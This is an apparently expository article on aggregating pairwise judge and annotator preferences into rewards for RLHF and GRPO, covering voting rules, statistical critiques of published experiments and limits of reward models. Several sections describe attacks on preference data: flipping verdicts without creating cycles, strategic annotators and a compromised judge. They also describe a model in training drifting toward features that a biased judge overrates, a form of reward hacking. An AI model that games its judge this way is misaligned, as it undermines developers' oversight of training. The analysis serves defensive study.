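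An aggregation rule can catch a careless attacker if the dataset has several comparisons per prompt, because an isolated false verdict often creates cycles. With only one comparison per prompt, it can't detect any false verdict. Even with several, an attacker can avoid creating cycles. Suppose each pair in a group of eight responses is compared once, and the verdicts give a consistent order. Reversing all seven verdicts against the worst response puts it first and keeps the order consistent, so a rule has nothing to correct. In a dataset of 1,000 such groups, an attacker could do this to 12 of them by changing 0.3% of the verdicts.

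### Annotators with aims of their own

Annotators who don't want to damage a model may still misreport their preferences to get one they like better. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies this behaviour in a setting where each annotator has their own reward function and the developer wants to maximise the annotators' average reward.

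In one example, two annotators care about different features. Option X contains half a unit of each feature, and option Y contains three quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second.

| Option | Annotator 1's reward | Annotator 2's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Y | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

When the annotators report honestly, the developer's method chooses X. If annotator 1 pretends to dislike the second feature as much as annotator 2 likes it, their reports on that feature cancel out and the method chooses Y. Annotator 1 gains 0.25 and annotator 2 loses 0.5. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case a single strategic annotator can make an existing method's result almost arbitrarily bad.

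Complete protection against manipulation can greatly reduce average reward. A proof using the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method with k annotators achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward, or a tenth with ten annotators.

One proposed method gets better results by allowing annotators a small incentive to lie. It fits a separate reward function to each annotator's data and takes the median weight for each feature. If three annotators give a feature weights of 1, 2 and 6, the median is 2. If the third annotator claims 60 instead, the median stays at 2, while the mean rises from 3 to 21. The fitted weights are uncertain, so the method chooses the model with the best worst-case result across all weights that are plausible given the data.

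With d features and n comparisons per annotator, the most an annotator can gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(d/n), so four times as many comparisons halve the limit. The constant also depends on how well those comparisons cover the model's possible behaviours. The loss in average reward is at most proportional to

√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

ignoring logarithms and coverage. More annotators reduce the first term but increase the second. Doubling the number of annotators without increasing the second term requires four times as many comparisons from each.

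These guarantees assume that every reward is a linear function of known features, that the Bradley–Terry model describes the annotators' choices, and that the model can vary each feature independently of the others. The last assumption is doubtful for language because, for example, a response usually can't become more complete without also becoming longer. The median is still a useful idea for pooling annotators, but the guarantees don't transfer directly to a neural reward model.

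### Choosing the responses and the pairings

Adding or removing responses can change the result even if nobody alters a judgment. Voting theorists call this control. *Very Hard Electoral Control Problems* (2018) shows that under Kemeny, most forms of control are harder than NP-complete in the worst case. As with false judgments, this difficulty is no obstacle in a small group. Eight responses have only 255 non-empty subsets, and a program can compute the rankings for all of them in a fraction of a second.

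Condorcet consistency gives better protection against adding or removing responses. If A beats every other response, it still does after some of the others are removed, so it stays first under Kemeny, Slater, ranked pairs and Copeland. Adding a response can displace A only if the new response beats or ties with A. Under win rate, adding a response that loses to every other response can displace A, as in the earlier five-voter example where a weaker copy of B lifted B above A. The four rules protect only first place, and only when there is a Condorcet winner. Without one, duplicates can change the result under all of them except ranked pairs, as the earlier clone examples show.

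The choice of pairings also matters if the judge doesn't compare every pair. Suppose the judge prefers response A to B, B to C, and C to A, and the winner of the first comparison meets the remaining response. If A and B meet first, A wins and then loses to C. Whichever response sits out the first comparison wins, so the person who sets the order can pick the winner even if the judge answers honestly. Random pairings prevent this, but the result then depends on chance.

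A developer who filters annotators has similar influence, and can decide a close result through what appears to be quality control. *Kemeny Consensus Complexity* gives an example with three voters who rank A, B, C, one who ranks A, C, B, and one who ranks C, B, A. Suppose someone wants the result A, C, B and can discard one voter. Discarding the voter who ranks C, B, A, and so disagrees most with that goal, doesn't work because B still beats C 3–1. Discarding one of the three who rank A, B, C ties B with C and makes A, C, B one of two optimal rankings.

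### Pressure from the model in training

The model in training supplies the candidate responses, not the votes, and it can exploit the judge without planning to. If the judge overrates some feature, responses with that feature get higher rewards on average and become more common.

Suppose 5% of a model's responses have such a feature, and each update raises the odds of it by 10%. After 30 updates, 48% of responses have it, and after 60 updates, 94% do. This can happen without the model representing the judge or intending to mislead it. Strategyproof methods don't help, because they make honest reporting the best policy for a voter, and the model isn't reporting preferences.

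The errors that aggregation can't fix also have more effect on training. Random errors reward different features in different groups, so they mostly average out over thousands of updates, but a consistent bias has the same effect in every group.

The problem becomes harder to notice as it gets worse. The feature can mislead the judge only in pairs where one response has it and the other doesn't. In the example, these make up about 10% of pairs at the start. Their share rises to 50% as the feature spreads, then falls to 11% when 94% of responses have it. By then, the judge's verdicts within a group may be accurate again, because nearly all the responses share the flaw. Neither a low cycle rate nor good accuracy within groups would reveal it. A developer needs a check outside the training loop, such as human ratings of recent responses or, for code, tests that the judge doesn't control.

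### Which threats are realistic?

A developer who runs a single judge has no strategic voters, so the theorems on strategyproofness matter little in practice. The main threat is training pressure, though near-copies and weak responses can also shift the ranking. If the judge model comes from another company, it could have undisclosed preferences, and no aggregation rule can limit their influence. A judge that makes every comparison and is consistent can impose any order under four of the five rules, and under win rate too if its verdicts on each pair are unanimous.

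Outside annotators can submit false reports or flip labels. The risk is greatest when annotators have a stake in the result, for example on political questions, or when one person supplies a large share of the judgments. Assigning several people to each pair and limiting each person's share makes an attack harder under any rule. Public datasets are also at risk, and an attacker may be able to read all the other judgments first.

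A developer who uses several judge models can also limit the damage from one compromised judge. If three judges each make one call per pair, the compromised one can change the majority only on pairs where the other two disagree. Copeland and Slater use only the majority, so its votes on other pairs don't affect the ranking. Under win rate and Kemeny, it can still affect the ranking by turning a 3–0 result into 2–1. This is a good reason to prefer majority-only rules when the developer distrusts one particular judge, but these rules don't protect against a bias that two of the three judges share.

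## How does a ranking become a reward, and does the rule change the trained model?

GRPO weights each response's contribution to the update by one number, its advantage. Two different rankings can therefore produce nearly the same update. The update also depends on how a program converts ranks into numbers, so it can differ even when the ranking is the same.

### The advantage formula

If response i has reward s_i in a group of n, its advantage is

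A_i = (s_i − μ) / σ, where σ² = (1/n) · Σ (s_j − μ)²

and μ is the group's mean reward.

In the four-response example with 66 judge calls, Copeland gives A and B a score of 1 and C and D a score of −1. The scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the advantages equal the scores.

The simplest way to turn a ranking into rewards is to give each response the number of responses ranked below it, here 3, 2, 1 and 0. Subtracting the mean, 1.5, and dividing by the standard deviation, 1.12, gives advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 from first place to last. Alternatively, a program can delete the arrows that the ranking reverses and count each response's net wins (wins minus losses) among the rest. Slater's ranking, A, B, D, C, reverses only C's win over A. Deleting that arrow leaves net wins of 2, 1, −1 and −2, and the advantages become 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26.

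| Rule and conversion | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland, scores | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Slater, places | 1.34 | 0.45 | −1.34 | −0.45 |
| Slater, net wins after deletion | 1.26 | 0.63 | −1.26 | −0.63 |
| Kemeny, places | 0.45 | −0.45 | 1.34 | −1.34 |
| Ranked pairs, places | −0.45 | −1.34 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| Win rate | 1.40 | −1.40 | 0.20 | −0.20 |

The rule clearly matters here. D gets the strongest push down under Kemeny and the strongest push up under ranked pairs.

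Counting net wins after deletion doesn't always preserve the ranking. Kemeny's ranking C, A, B, D reverses D→C and B→C, and without those two arrows A and C tie on one net win each. Counting net wins can even put two responses in the opposite order. Suppose there are seven responses, numbered 1 to 7, and each beats all those after it, except that 7 beats 1, 3 and 5. Removing every cycle takes at least three deletions, and the numerical order is one of the rankings that require only three. After those deletions, response 6 has one win and five losses, while response 7 has three losses and no wins. Response 7 therefore gets the higher reward, although it lost to 6 and ranks below it. A developer who wants rewards that follow the ranking should base them on each response's place in it.

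### What ties and discarded margins do to learning

The squared advantages in a group add up to n, the number of responses, unless all the rewards are equal. By this measure, a rule therefore can't make the whole update stronger or weaker. It only changes how that total is divided among the responses.

Tied responses get the same advantage. If every response ties, as in an even three-response cycle under Copeland or win rate, all the advantages are zero. A rule that must produce a strict ranking instead picks one of three equally good orders, and the model trains on it with advantages as large as those from a ranking with no cycle.

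Using places also discards the size of each gap. Suppose two good responses have win rates of 0.82 and 0.78, and two bad ones have 0.22 and 0.18. With win rate as the reward, the advantages are 1.06, 0.93, −0.93 and −1.06. With places, they are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, which makes the gap between the two good responses nearly seven times as large. If the judge could barely tell those two responses apart, most of that gap is noise.

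Dividing by σ keeps the relative gaps between win rates in a group but removes their absolute size. Win rates of 0.52, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.48 give advantages of 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26, as large as those from a group with clear differences. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this an "illusory advantage". They trained image generators with reward models that scored one image at a time. The scores bunched together, as in the travel-planning experiments described earlier, and the generators increasingly produced unnaturally dark or oversaturated images while their scores kept rising.

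One remedy is to compare the images in pairs and use win rates, which spread out more. But win rates can spread out even when the judge chooses at random. If a judge tossed a coin for each of the 28 pairs in a group of eight, the standard deviation of the win counts would typically be about 1.3, compared with 2.3 for a perfectly consistent order. After rewards are divided by their group's standard deviation, the random group affects training as strongly as the consistent one.

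Before the division, win counts do contain a measure of how consistent the judge was. With one call per pair and no ties, their variance is

(n² − 1)/12 − 2c/n,

where c is the number of three-response cycles. With one call per pair, the four-response example has two such cycles, which cut the variance from 1.25 to 0.25. A developer who skipped the division would automatically give contradictory groups less weight. Standard GRPO removes this effect, and so does a rule that turns every group into a complete ranking.

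### Three rewards with identical advantages

Several rewards that researchers compare in experiments are the same reward on different scales. Suppose the judge compares every pair of responses. Let y_ij be 1 if response i beat response j, −1 if it lost, and 0 if they tied. Let c_i, Copeland's net wins for response i, be the sum of y_ij over all other responses j.

If a tie counts as half a win, each comparison adds (1 + y_ij)/2 to the number of wins. The win rate is therefore

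w_i = 1/2 + c_i / (2(n − 1)).

HodgeRank, from *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, is the least-squares fit described earlier. It chooses scores h that add up to zero and minimise the sum of (h_i − h_j − y_ij)² over all pairs. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to h_i is zero, so

Σ (h_i − h_j) = c_i, summing over all j other than i.

Because the scores add up to zero, the left side equals n·h_i. Hence h_i = c_i/n.

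All three rewards have the form a·c_i + b with a positive. Subtracting the mean removes b, and dividing by the standard deviation removes a, so the advantages are identical in every group, with or without cycles. (Programs often add a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero, which makes a negligible difference.)

The equivalence fails if the judge skips pairs, if a tie counts as less than half a win, or if a developer adds a second reward, such as one for correct formatting, before computing advantages. In a group of eight, win rates run from 0 to 1 and net wins from −7 to 7, so the same formatting bonus would be 14 times as large relative to win rates as to net wins.

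### Topological Consensus Rewards

Liu and colleagues have run the most direct test of cycle removal during training. Their method, Topological Consensus Rewards, works as follows:

1. The judge compares every pair in the group once, and the program draws an arrow for each verdict that isn't a tie.
2. The greedy procedure described earlier orders the responses.
3. The program deletes every arrow that contradicts this order.
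4. Each response's reward is its net wins among the remaining arrows.

In the four-response example with one call per pair, the greedy procedure can return either the order A, B, D, C or the order B, A, D, C. The first order gives A an advantage of 1.26 and B an advantage of 0.63, and the second swaps these values.

The judge was Qwen3-32B, an open model, and the prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. Arena-Hard, the main benchmark, has a stronger model (here GPT-4.1) judge answers to difficult user requests. Over five training runs per method with different random seeds, the average scores were:

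| Reward | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|
| Topological Consensus Rewards | 52.9 ± 1.1 |
| HodgeRank | 52.5 ± 1.0 |
| Win rate | 51.6 ± 1.0 |

If the ± figures are standard deviations across seeds, the 1.3-point lead over win rate has a standard error of √(1.1²/5 + 1.0²/5) = 0.66, which gives t = 1.96 on 8 degrees of freedom. A difference at least this large would occur about 9% of the time if the two methods were equally good. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.2 to 2.8 points, so the result is encouraging but doesn't establish a gain.

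According to the proof, HodgeRank and win rate should give identical advantages if ties count as half a win, so the 0.9-point gap between them is puzzling. The published pseudocode for HodgeRank records a tie as 0, as the proof requires. The win-rate baseline follows *Pref-GRPO*, whose formula counts only wins, so a tie adds nothing to either side's score. Liu and colleagues don't specify whether their baseline also counts only wins.

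How ties are counted can change the order. Suppose A ties with B and with C, and B beats C. If a tie counts as half a win, A comes second. If only wins count, A shares last place with C, although it never lost. Ties could also affect more groups than cycles do. With its most accurate prompt, about 8% of Qwen3-32B's verdicts were ties. At that rate, if ties were independent, roughly 90% of groups of eight would contain at least one.

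The evidence that removing cycles helps is weaker than the headline comparison suggests, however the baseline handled ties. If the baseline counted ties as half a win, it used the same reward as HodgeRank, and the 0.9-point gap between them is chance. Pooling their ten runs gives an average of 52.05, which reduces the lead of Topological Consensus Rewards to about 0.85 points, with t of about 1.4. If the baseline ignored ties, HodgeRank is the proper comparison for cycle removal, because it treats ties the same way as Topological Consensus Rewards. The lead is then 0.4 points, with t of about 0.6.

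There is also reason to expect only a small effect. In a group without cycles, the program deletes nothing, so Topological Consensus Rewards gives the same advantages as win rate with half-wins for ties. By the earlier estimate, 30–45% of groups of eight would contain a cycle. If a single wrong arrow creates the cycle and the program deletes one arrow to break it, the advantages with and without the deletion still correlate above 0.99, whichever pair the judge got wrong. Replacing net wins with exact Slater places lowers the correlation only to about 0.98. Small differences could add up over many updates if they consistently pointed in one direction, and a noisier judge would produce larger ones. Still, it would be surprising if such similar rewards regularly trained models that differ by more than a point.

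### Earlier results and the dose-response question

The first version of the same paper, *Taming the Judge*, reported a similar lead for an earlier form of the method. It trained Qwen3-14B with GRPO and Qwen3-8B with GSPO, a related algorithm. Each reported score is the highest Arena-Hard result from any training step in two runs.

| Reward | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.0 | 49.0 |
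| Separate score for each response | 48.5 | 50.0 |
| One judge call that ranks the whole group | 49.7 | 50.8 |
| Win rate | 51.4 | 51.8 |
| Elo ratings | 51.8 | 51.1 |
| Net wins after removing cycles | 52.7 | 52.3 |

Choosing the best step favors lucky fluctuations, and two runs are too few to measure them. The Elo results give a sense of their size. Elo ratings settle when each response's expected wins match its actual wins, so they rank responses in the same order as win rate. Yet Elo was 0.4 points better than win rate in one column and 0.7 worse in the other. The bottom three rewards in the table differ by about this much, while separate scores and win rate differ by 2.9 points in one column and 1.8 in the other.

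Cycle removal's lead also didn't carry over to every benchmark. On WritingBench, win rate scored higher for the smaller model, 8.373 to 8.322, while cycle removal scored higher for the larger one, 8.416 to 8.402.

If removing cycles caused the gain, the gain should be larger where there are more cycles. We can check this roughly using the four judge prompts described earlier.

| Groups with a cycle | Win rate | Cycles removed | Gain |
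|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 51.4 | 52.0 | 0.6 |
| 5.7% | 50.0 | 51.1 | 1.1 |
| 6.3% | 51.2 | 52.7 | 1.5 |
| 6.7% | 51.0 | 51.6 | 0.6 |

The prompt with the most cycles and the one with the fewest produced the same gain. Every gain is positive, which is some evidence of an effect, but four points can't establish a trend. The most accurate prompt also led to a slightly worse model than the cautious prompt did under both rewards, so the benchmark may not be sensitive enough to detect differences in feedback quality.

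The later version also has a discrepancy. Its main comparison gives Topological Consensus Rewards 52.9, while its comparison of prompts gives 51.8 for what appears to be the same method with the same prompt. This 1.1-point difference is almost as large as the method's lead over win rate.

The best evidence for a real effect comes from weaker judges. In the first version, cycle removal led win rate by an average of 1.3 points across three judges. The lead was 2.27 points with Qwen3-14B as the judge, so it averaged about 0.8 with the other two. A less capable judge probably makes more random errors, so we would expect a larger lead there if cleaning removes noise. Cycle removal also stayed ahead at every group size from four to seven, but its lead didn't grow steadily, even though larger groups should contain more cycles.

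### Why breaking cycles at random did not help

Liu and colleagues also tested two cruder ways to remove cycles. Random deletion finds a cycle, deletes one of its arrows at random and repeats until no cycles remain. Random reversal does the same but reverses the arrow instead of deleting it. In the first version's experiment, random deletion scored 51.6 and random reversal 51.0, compared with 51.2 for win rate and 52.7 for the full method.

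A cycle of three responses shows why random deletion adds nothing. Suppose the true order is A, B, C and the judge wrongly prefers C to A. Each deletion produces a different order:

| Deleted arrow | Resulting order | Reward for A | Reward for B | Reward for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C→A | A, B, C | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| A→B | B, C, A | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| B→C | C, A, B | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Deletion gives each response a reward that varies randomly but averages zero, while win rate gives it zero every time. As a result, a group that would not have changed the model under win rate pushes it in a random direction under deletion.

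Slater's rule also requires a guess on this cycle. But when several cycles share a single wrong verdict, it identifies that verdict, as explained earlier. Two times out of three, deleting a random verdict from a three-response cycle removes a correct one and leaves the other cycles in place.

Mistakes do more damage when arrows are reversed instead of deleted. Deleting a correct arrow removes one response's win and the other's loss, so each response's net wins change by one. Reversing the arrow changes them by two and adds a preference that the judge never expressed. It can also create new cycles, which lead to further reversals. Liu and colleagues conclude that badly chosen reversals do more harm than deletions. The argument is sound, but a score 0.2 points below win rate is too small a difference to confirm it.

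### Ranking-based Reward Construction

Topological Consensus Rewards can't use margins because it has only one verdict per pair. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, August 2026) does use them. Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained their own judges on about 40,000 human preference labels with written explanations, then used them to compare eight responses per prompt. In the full version, the judge makes eight calls on each pair, and a conflict step turns the results into a ranking. Each response's reward is 0.1 times the number of responses ranked below it.

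The paper presents the conflict step as an application of Kemeny's rule and proves that a Kemeny ranking agrees with as many calls as possible. But its algorithm locks in the largest margins first, which is the ranked pairs procedure, and the two rules can produce different rankings, as they did in the four-response example. The proof therefore doesn't apply to the rewards that trained the models, although ranked pairs can still approximate Kemeny's rule.

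Eight calls allow only five possible margins for a pair (0, 2, 4, 6 and 8), so many of the 28 pairs must have equal margins. The published algorithm doesn't specify how to order those pairs.

The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge compares the trained model's answers with a reference model's. The model trained was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which wrote out its reasoning before each answer.

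| Reward | 3B judge | 8B judge | Training hours, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's probability that the response beats a reference | 31.4% | 35.8% | 10.5 |
| All pairs, one call each | 36.4% | 38.7% | 13.2 |
| All pairs, eight calls each and the conflict step | 37.8% | 40.0% | 15.2 |
| Eight fixed anchors, one call each | 35.8% | 39.4% | 10.6 |
| Eight fixed anchors, eight calls each | 37.5% | 41.3% | 11.8 |

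The largest gain comes from counting wins instead of using the judge's probabilities as rewards. More judge calls don't explain this gain, because when Wang and colleagues gave the probability method the same number of calls, it reached 32.8% with the 3B judge, still 3.6 points behind comparing all pairs with one call each. They attribute the gap to saturated probabilities. In a related model that rated one response at a time, only 11.7% of the probabilities fell between 0.1 and 0.9. Reading the judge's probabilities from a single call may therefore not give useful margins, since a judge that reasons first may be almost certain of every verdict.

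The main results don't separate the effect of the conflict step from that of the eight-fold voting, because the researchers added both at once. Together they added 1.4 points with the 3B judge and 1.3 with the 8B judge. The anchor version, which compares each response only with fixed answers and has no conflict step, offers an indirect comparison. Voting alone added 1.7 and 1.9 points there, at least as much as the two added together in the all-pairs version.

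An ablation in the appendix removes only the conflict step. Without it, AlpacaEval 2 scores fell by 0.6 points with the 3B judge and 1.9 with the 8B judge, and scores on MMLU-Redux, a test of knowledge, fell by 1.3 and 1.5. The researchers don't state whether both versions used eight calls per pair, but they probably kept the voting in both. Removing the voting as well would have produced the plain all-pairs version in the table above, and the AlpacaEval 2 losses would have been 1.4 and 1.3 points instead of 0.6 and 1.9.

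On that reading, the ablation is the best available evidence that ranked pairs improves on counting wins when the margins are informative, but it is still thin. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so each win rate has a sampling error of about 1.7 points, and the paper doesn't report repeated training runs. The 8B result also implies that voting without the conflict step scored 38.1%, slightly worse than a single call per pair, which is hard to believe given how much voting helped the anchor version. Chance probably accounts for part of the 1.9 points.

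The anchor version did best overall with the 8B judge, but it used more comparisons. Pairing eight responses with eight anchors makes 64 pairs, compared with 28 pairs within the group. Wang and colleagues nonetheless report shorter training times for the anchor version. For a group of n responses, an anchor design uses fewer comparisons than all pairs only if it has fewer than (n − 1)/2 anchors, which means at most three for a group of eight.

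The scaling factor experiments show that the conversion can matter even when the ranking stays the same. Results were stable when each place was worth between 0.05 and 0.5, and got worse above 1. By the proof above, multiplying every reward in a group by the same factor doesn't change the advantages. Wang and colleagues suggest that large factors amplify noise, but a simpler explanation is the reward of 1 they add for correct formatting when the model writes out its reasoning. At 0.1 per place, the best and worst responses differ by only 0.7, so any correctly formatted response outscores any badly formatted one. At 10 per place, the formatting reward has little effect. The factor sets the balance between the two rewards, so a developer who combines a ranking with other rewards has to choose it deliberately.

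### Cleaning stored comparisons

In offline training, developers clean the comparisons before training on them. Hu and colleagues' method, PGED, merges several judges' preference graphs into one, giving more weight to verdicts with more support, and then removes arrows until no cycle is left. Developers can use the order of the responses in the resulting graph to select the best ones for fine-tuning. The merging step already cancels some of each judge's random errors, so an improvement over a single judge doesn't by itself show that removing cycles helped.

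Yu and colleagues' method, ELSPR, filters out comparisons that cause contradictions from a judge's training data and fine-tunes the judge on the rest. The fine-tuned judge gives contradictory judgments less often, which is useful for anyone ranking models, but a consistent judge can still be biased. Filtering also tends to remove close pairs, which a judge most needs to learn.

Deleting a comparison is safer than reversing it here too. Deleting it leaves DPO or a reward model with one fewer training example, while reversing it pushes training toward a preference that no judge expressed.

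A developer can also leave the data alone and build the aggregation rule into the loss function of the reward model. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, propose losses for Kemeny and Copeland. Let Δ be the reward of the first response minus that of the second, and let y be 1 if the judge preferred the first and −1 otherwise. The Kemeny loss for one call is

σ(−yΔ/τ).

σ is the logistic function from the DPO loss. As τ shrinks, the loss approaches 1 if the rewards contradict the call and 0 if they agree with it. The total loss therefore approaches the number of contradicted calls, which Kemeny's rule minimises. A smooth version of this loss works with ordinary gradient training, unlike a search over rankings.

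The Copeland loss is

−y · tanh[β(σ(Δ/τ) − 1/2)] + (λ/2)Δ².

An and colleagues prove that, for a single pair, the loss favours the response that won the majority of calls. Most sensible losses do that, including Bradley–Terry's. With several pairs, the loss doesn't lead to Copeland's rule. If β is very large, the first term becomes −1 for each call that matches the order of the rewards and 1 for each call that doesn't, so minimising the total again gives Kemeny's ranking. If λ is large instead, the reward differences stay small and the first term is nearly linear. The loss then amounts to a least-squares fit to the margins, which gives the win-rate order.

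On the 66 calls in the four-response example, the first setting would rank the responses C, A, B, D, and the second would rank them A, C, D, B. Neither matches Copeland, which ties A with B and C with D. To get Copeland's scores, a developer could replace the calls on each pair with their majority verdict and then fit by least squares, as the proof above shows. An and colleagues tested their losses in synthetic experiments, so the effect on a language model is unknown.

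### What a direct comparison would need

The clearest test would be to train the same model with Kemeny, Slater, ranked pairs and Copeland rewards computed from the same kind of judgments. No published study appears to have done this. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) applies Copeland, ranked pairs, Kemeny and Schulze's rule, but it uses them to rank finished models by their answers to test questions. When each model makes one attempt per question and is either right or wrong, the margin between two models is the difference in their numbers of correct answers, so no cycle can occur and all four rules rank the models by accuracy.

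A training comparison would need several judge calls per pair, since Kemeny and Slater are the same rule when each pair gets only one call. It would also have to treat ties and convert rankings into rewards the same way under every rule. Otherwise, researchers could mistake the effect of deleting arrows, or of spacing the places evenly, for the effect of the rule.

The number of training runs needed is the greater obstacle. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, Arena-Hard scores varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point. With that much variation, an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference between two rules requires about 16 runs per rule, and detecting a half-point difference requires about 63.

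Before running a training comparison, a developer can check how much the rules differ without any training or extra judge calls. The developer saves the judge's verdicts from a few thousand groups, computes the advantages under each rule and measures how strongly they correlate. If two rules give advantages with a correlation above 0.99 in almost every group, a training comparison is unlikely to be worthwhile. If the correlations are much lower, the developer can send the groups where the rules disagree to human raters, who can judge which rule put the better response first.

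## What happens when a reward model must score new responses?

After developers clean a stored dataset, the reward model they fit to it must score responses that no judge has compared. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) identifies this as a basic difference from voting, where every candidate is on the ballot. Fitting the model can also undo the cleaning, because a reward model learns from comparisons rather than from a ranking. The order that Kemeny's or Copeland's rule produces affects later training only if the fitted rewards reproduce it.

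### The Bradley–Terry loss ranks by win rate

Developers usually choose the rewards that minimise the Bradley–Terry loss,

L(r) = the sum of log(1 + exp(−(r(w) − r(l)))) over all judge calls,

where w is the winner of a call and l the loser. A call adds almost nothing if the winner's reward is far above the loser's, and a lot if it is far below.

Suppose the judge made k calls on every pair, and each response can get any reward. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each reward is zero, so for every response x

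calls won by x = k · the sum of σ(r(x) − r(y)) over all other responses y.

The right side is the number of wins the model predicts. If we add k/2 to both sides, as if x had also tied with itself, the right side becomes k · f(r(x)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(y)) over all responses. This f is the same increasing function for every response, so more wins always mean a higher reward, and the fit orders responses by win rate, as Borda does. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give this proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* and trace its central equation back to Zermelo.

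In the four-response example, the rewards fitted to the 66 calls are 0.33 for A, 0.05 for C, −0.05 for D and −0.33 for B. The model gives A a 57% chance of beating C, although C won 10 of the 11 calls between them.

A developer who wants Kemeny's order, C, A, B, D, therefore has to change the data before the fit. Deleting the two pairs whose verdicts Kemeny overrules, C against D and B against C, isn't enough. Without those 22 calls, the fit puts C first and A second, but B and D tie with 7 wins each in 22 calls. B won 7 against D and none against A, while D won 4 against B and 3 against A. The minority calls on the remaining pairs are still in the data, and D's 3 wins against A cancel B's lead over D.

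### Majority labels give Copeland's order

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing all the judgments on a pair with one label for the majority winner. The derivation above still applies, but a response's wins are now the pairs in which it won the majority, so the rewards follow Copeland's order. In the four-response example, A and B each get a reward of 0.55, and C and D each get −0.55.

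Many datasets have only one label per pair, so ordinary training already works this way. Xiao and colleagues give this as one reason RLHF performs well even though its reward models can fail to rank a Condorcet winner first. The explanation is only partly convincing, because the derivation needs a label on every pair of responses, and a typical dataset compares only a few of the responses a model could write.

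With majority labels, a Condorcet winner never loses, so no finite reward is best for it, as with the unbeaten response in the earlier example with skipped pairs. A small penalty on large rewards, here (λ/2) · Σ r(x)², fixes this too. The penalty adds λt to f(t), and the sum is still increasing, so the responses are still ordered by wins.

### Cleaning also removes the scale

The same problem affects every response once the labels no longer conflict. Suppose the labels are A over B, B over C and A over C, and A, B and C have rewards c, 0 and −c. The loss is 0.75 for c = 1, 0.013 for c = 5 and 0.00009 for c = 10. It keeps falling as c grows, so no finite c minimizes it.

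Contradictory calls normally stop the gap between two responses' rewards from growing. If A beats B in four of five calls, the best-fitting gap is log 4, or 1.39, because a larger gap would make the one lost call too improbable. If A wins all five, a larger gap always fits better. So when a rule removes the calls that contradict its ranking, it also removes the evidence of how much better one response is than another.

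The scale then depends on the developer's training choices rather than on the judgments. With the penalty above, the best c in the three-label example is 1.8 for λ = 0.1, 3.4 for λ = 0.01 and 5.2 for λ = 0.001. Without a penalty, c depends on when the developer stops training.

*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) finds the same divergence in a common type of dataset. The judge picks the best of N responses, and the dataset pairs it with another of the N, so the better response always wins. If the rejected response comes from a fresh sample instead, it is sometimes the better one, and a finite solution exists. For a response that is better than a share F of all possible responses, the paper's formula gives a reward of about (N − 1) · log F plus a constant. The gap between a median response and one at the 90th percentile is then 1.8 for N =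 4 and 8.8 for N = 16, although the quality of the two responses hasn't changed.

How much this matters depends on the training algorithm. The classic method maximises reward with a penalty for departing from the original model. Halpern and colleagues explain that, in the ideal result, each response's original probability is multiplied by exp(β · r) and rescaled, where r is the response's reward and β controls the strength of training. With β = 1, a reward gap of 1.39 raises the odds of the better response fourfold, and a gap of 10 raises them about 22,000-fold. For DPO, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) cites an earlier warning that deterministic preferences can cause severe overfitting. GRPO is less sensitive because its advantages don't depend on the scale of the rewards.

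In return, fitting the reward model preserves the ranking, provided the model can produce rewards in that order. A reversed label adds at least log 2, or about 0.69, to the total loss, so once the total is below that, the rewards agree with every label.

### Some rankings are out of reach

A reward model has to compute its rewards from features of the text, which limits the rankings it can produce. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest case, which they call linear social choice. Each response c has a known list of d numbers, x_c, and its reward is

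r(c) = θ · x_c,

the sum of its features weighted by θ. The fit chooses only θ, which can then score any new response. Each voter also ranks responses by a weighted sum, with weights of their own.

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) illustrates the limit with three responses that have a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2. If the feature's weight is θ, their rewards are 0, θ and 2θ. A positive θ ranks the responses from highest feature value to lowest and a negative θ reverses that order, so the other four of the six rankings are impossible. If the feature is length and the judge prefers the medium-length response, no θ can put it first.

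A linear reward can produce more rankings when it has more features. With d features, it can produce every ranking of up to d + 1 responses, barring coincidences such as three points on a line. Beyond that, the share of rankings it can produce falls quickly as responses are added. With two features, it can produce at most 56 of the 40,320 rankings of eight responses.

### How a fit can reverse a unanimous preference

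With unrestricted rewards, the Bradley–Terry fit respects unanimous preferences, because Borda does. Ge and colleagues prove that this guarantee fails for linear rewards under nearly any convex loss, including the Bradley–Terry loss. Their counterexample has two groups of voters and six responses, in three pairs of near-copies. The groups agree on only one comparison, between two near-copies, and the fitted reward gets it wrong. Nasipuri and colleagues identify an incorrect value in the proof but say the result still holds once it is corrected.

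*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the failure with a smaller example that has one voter and a limit on the length of θ. The table shows this example with specific numbers.

| Response | Features | Voter's reward, weights (0.1, 1) | Reward with θ = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.1 | 1 |
| C | (−0.01, 0.01) | 0.009 | −0.01 |
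| B | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

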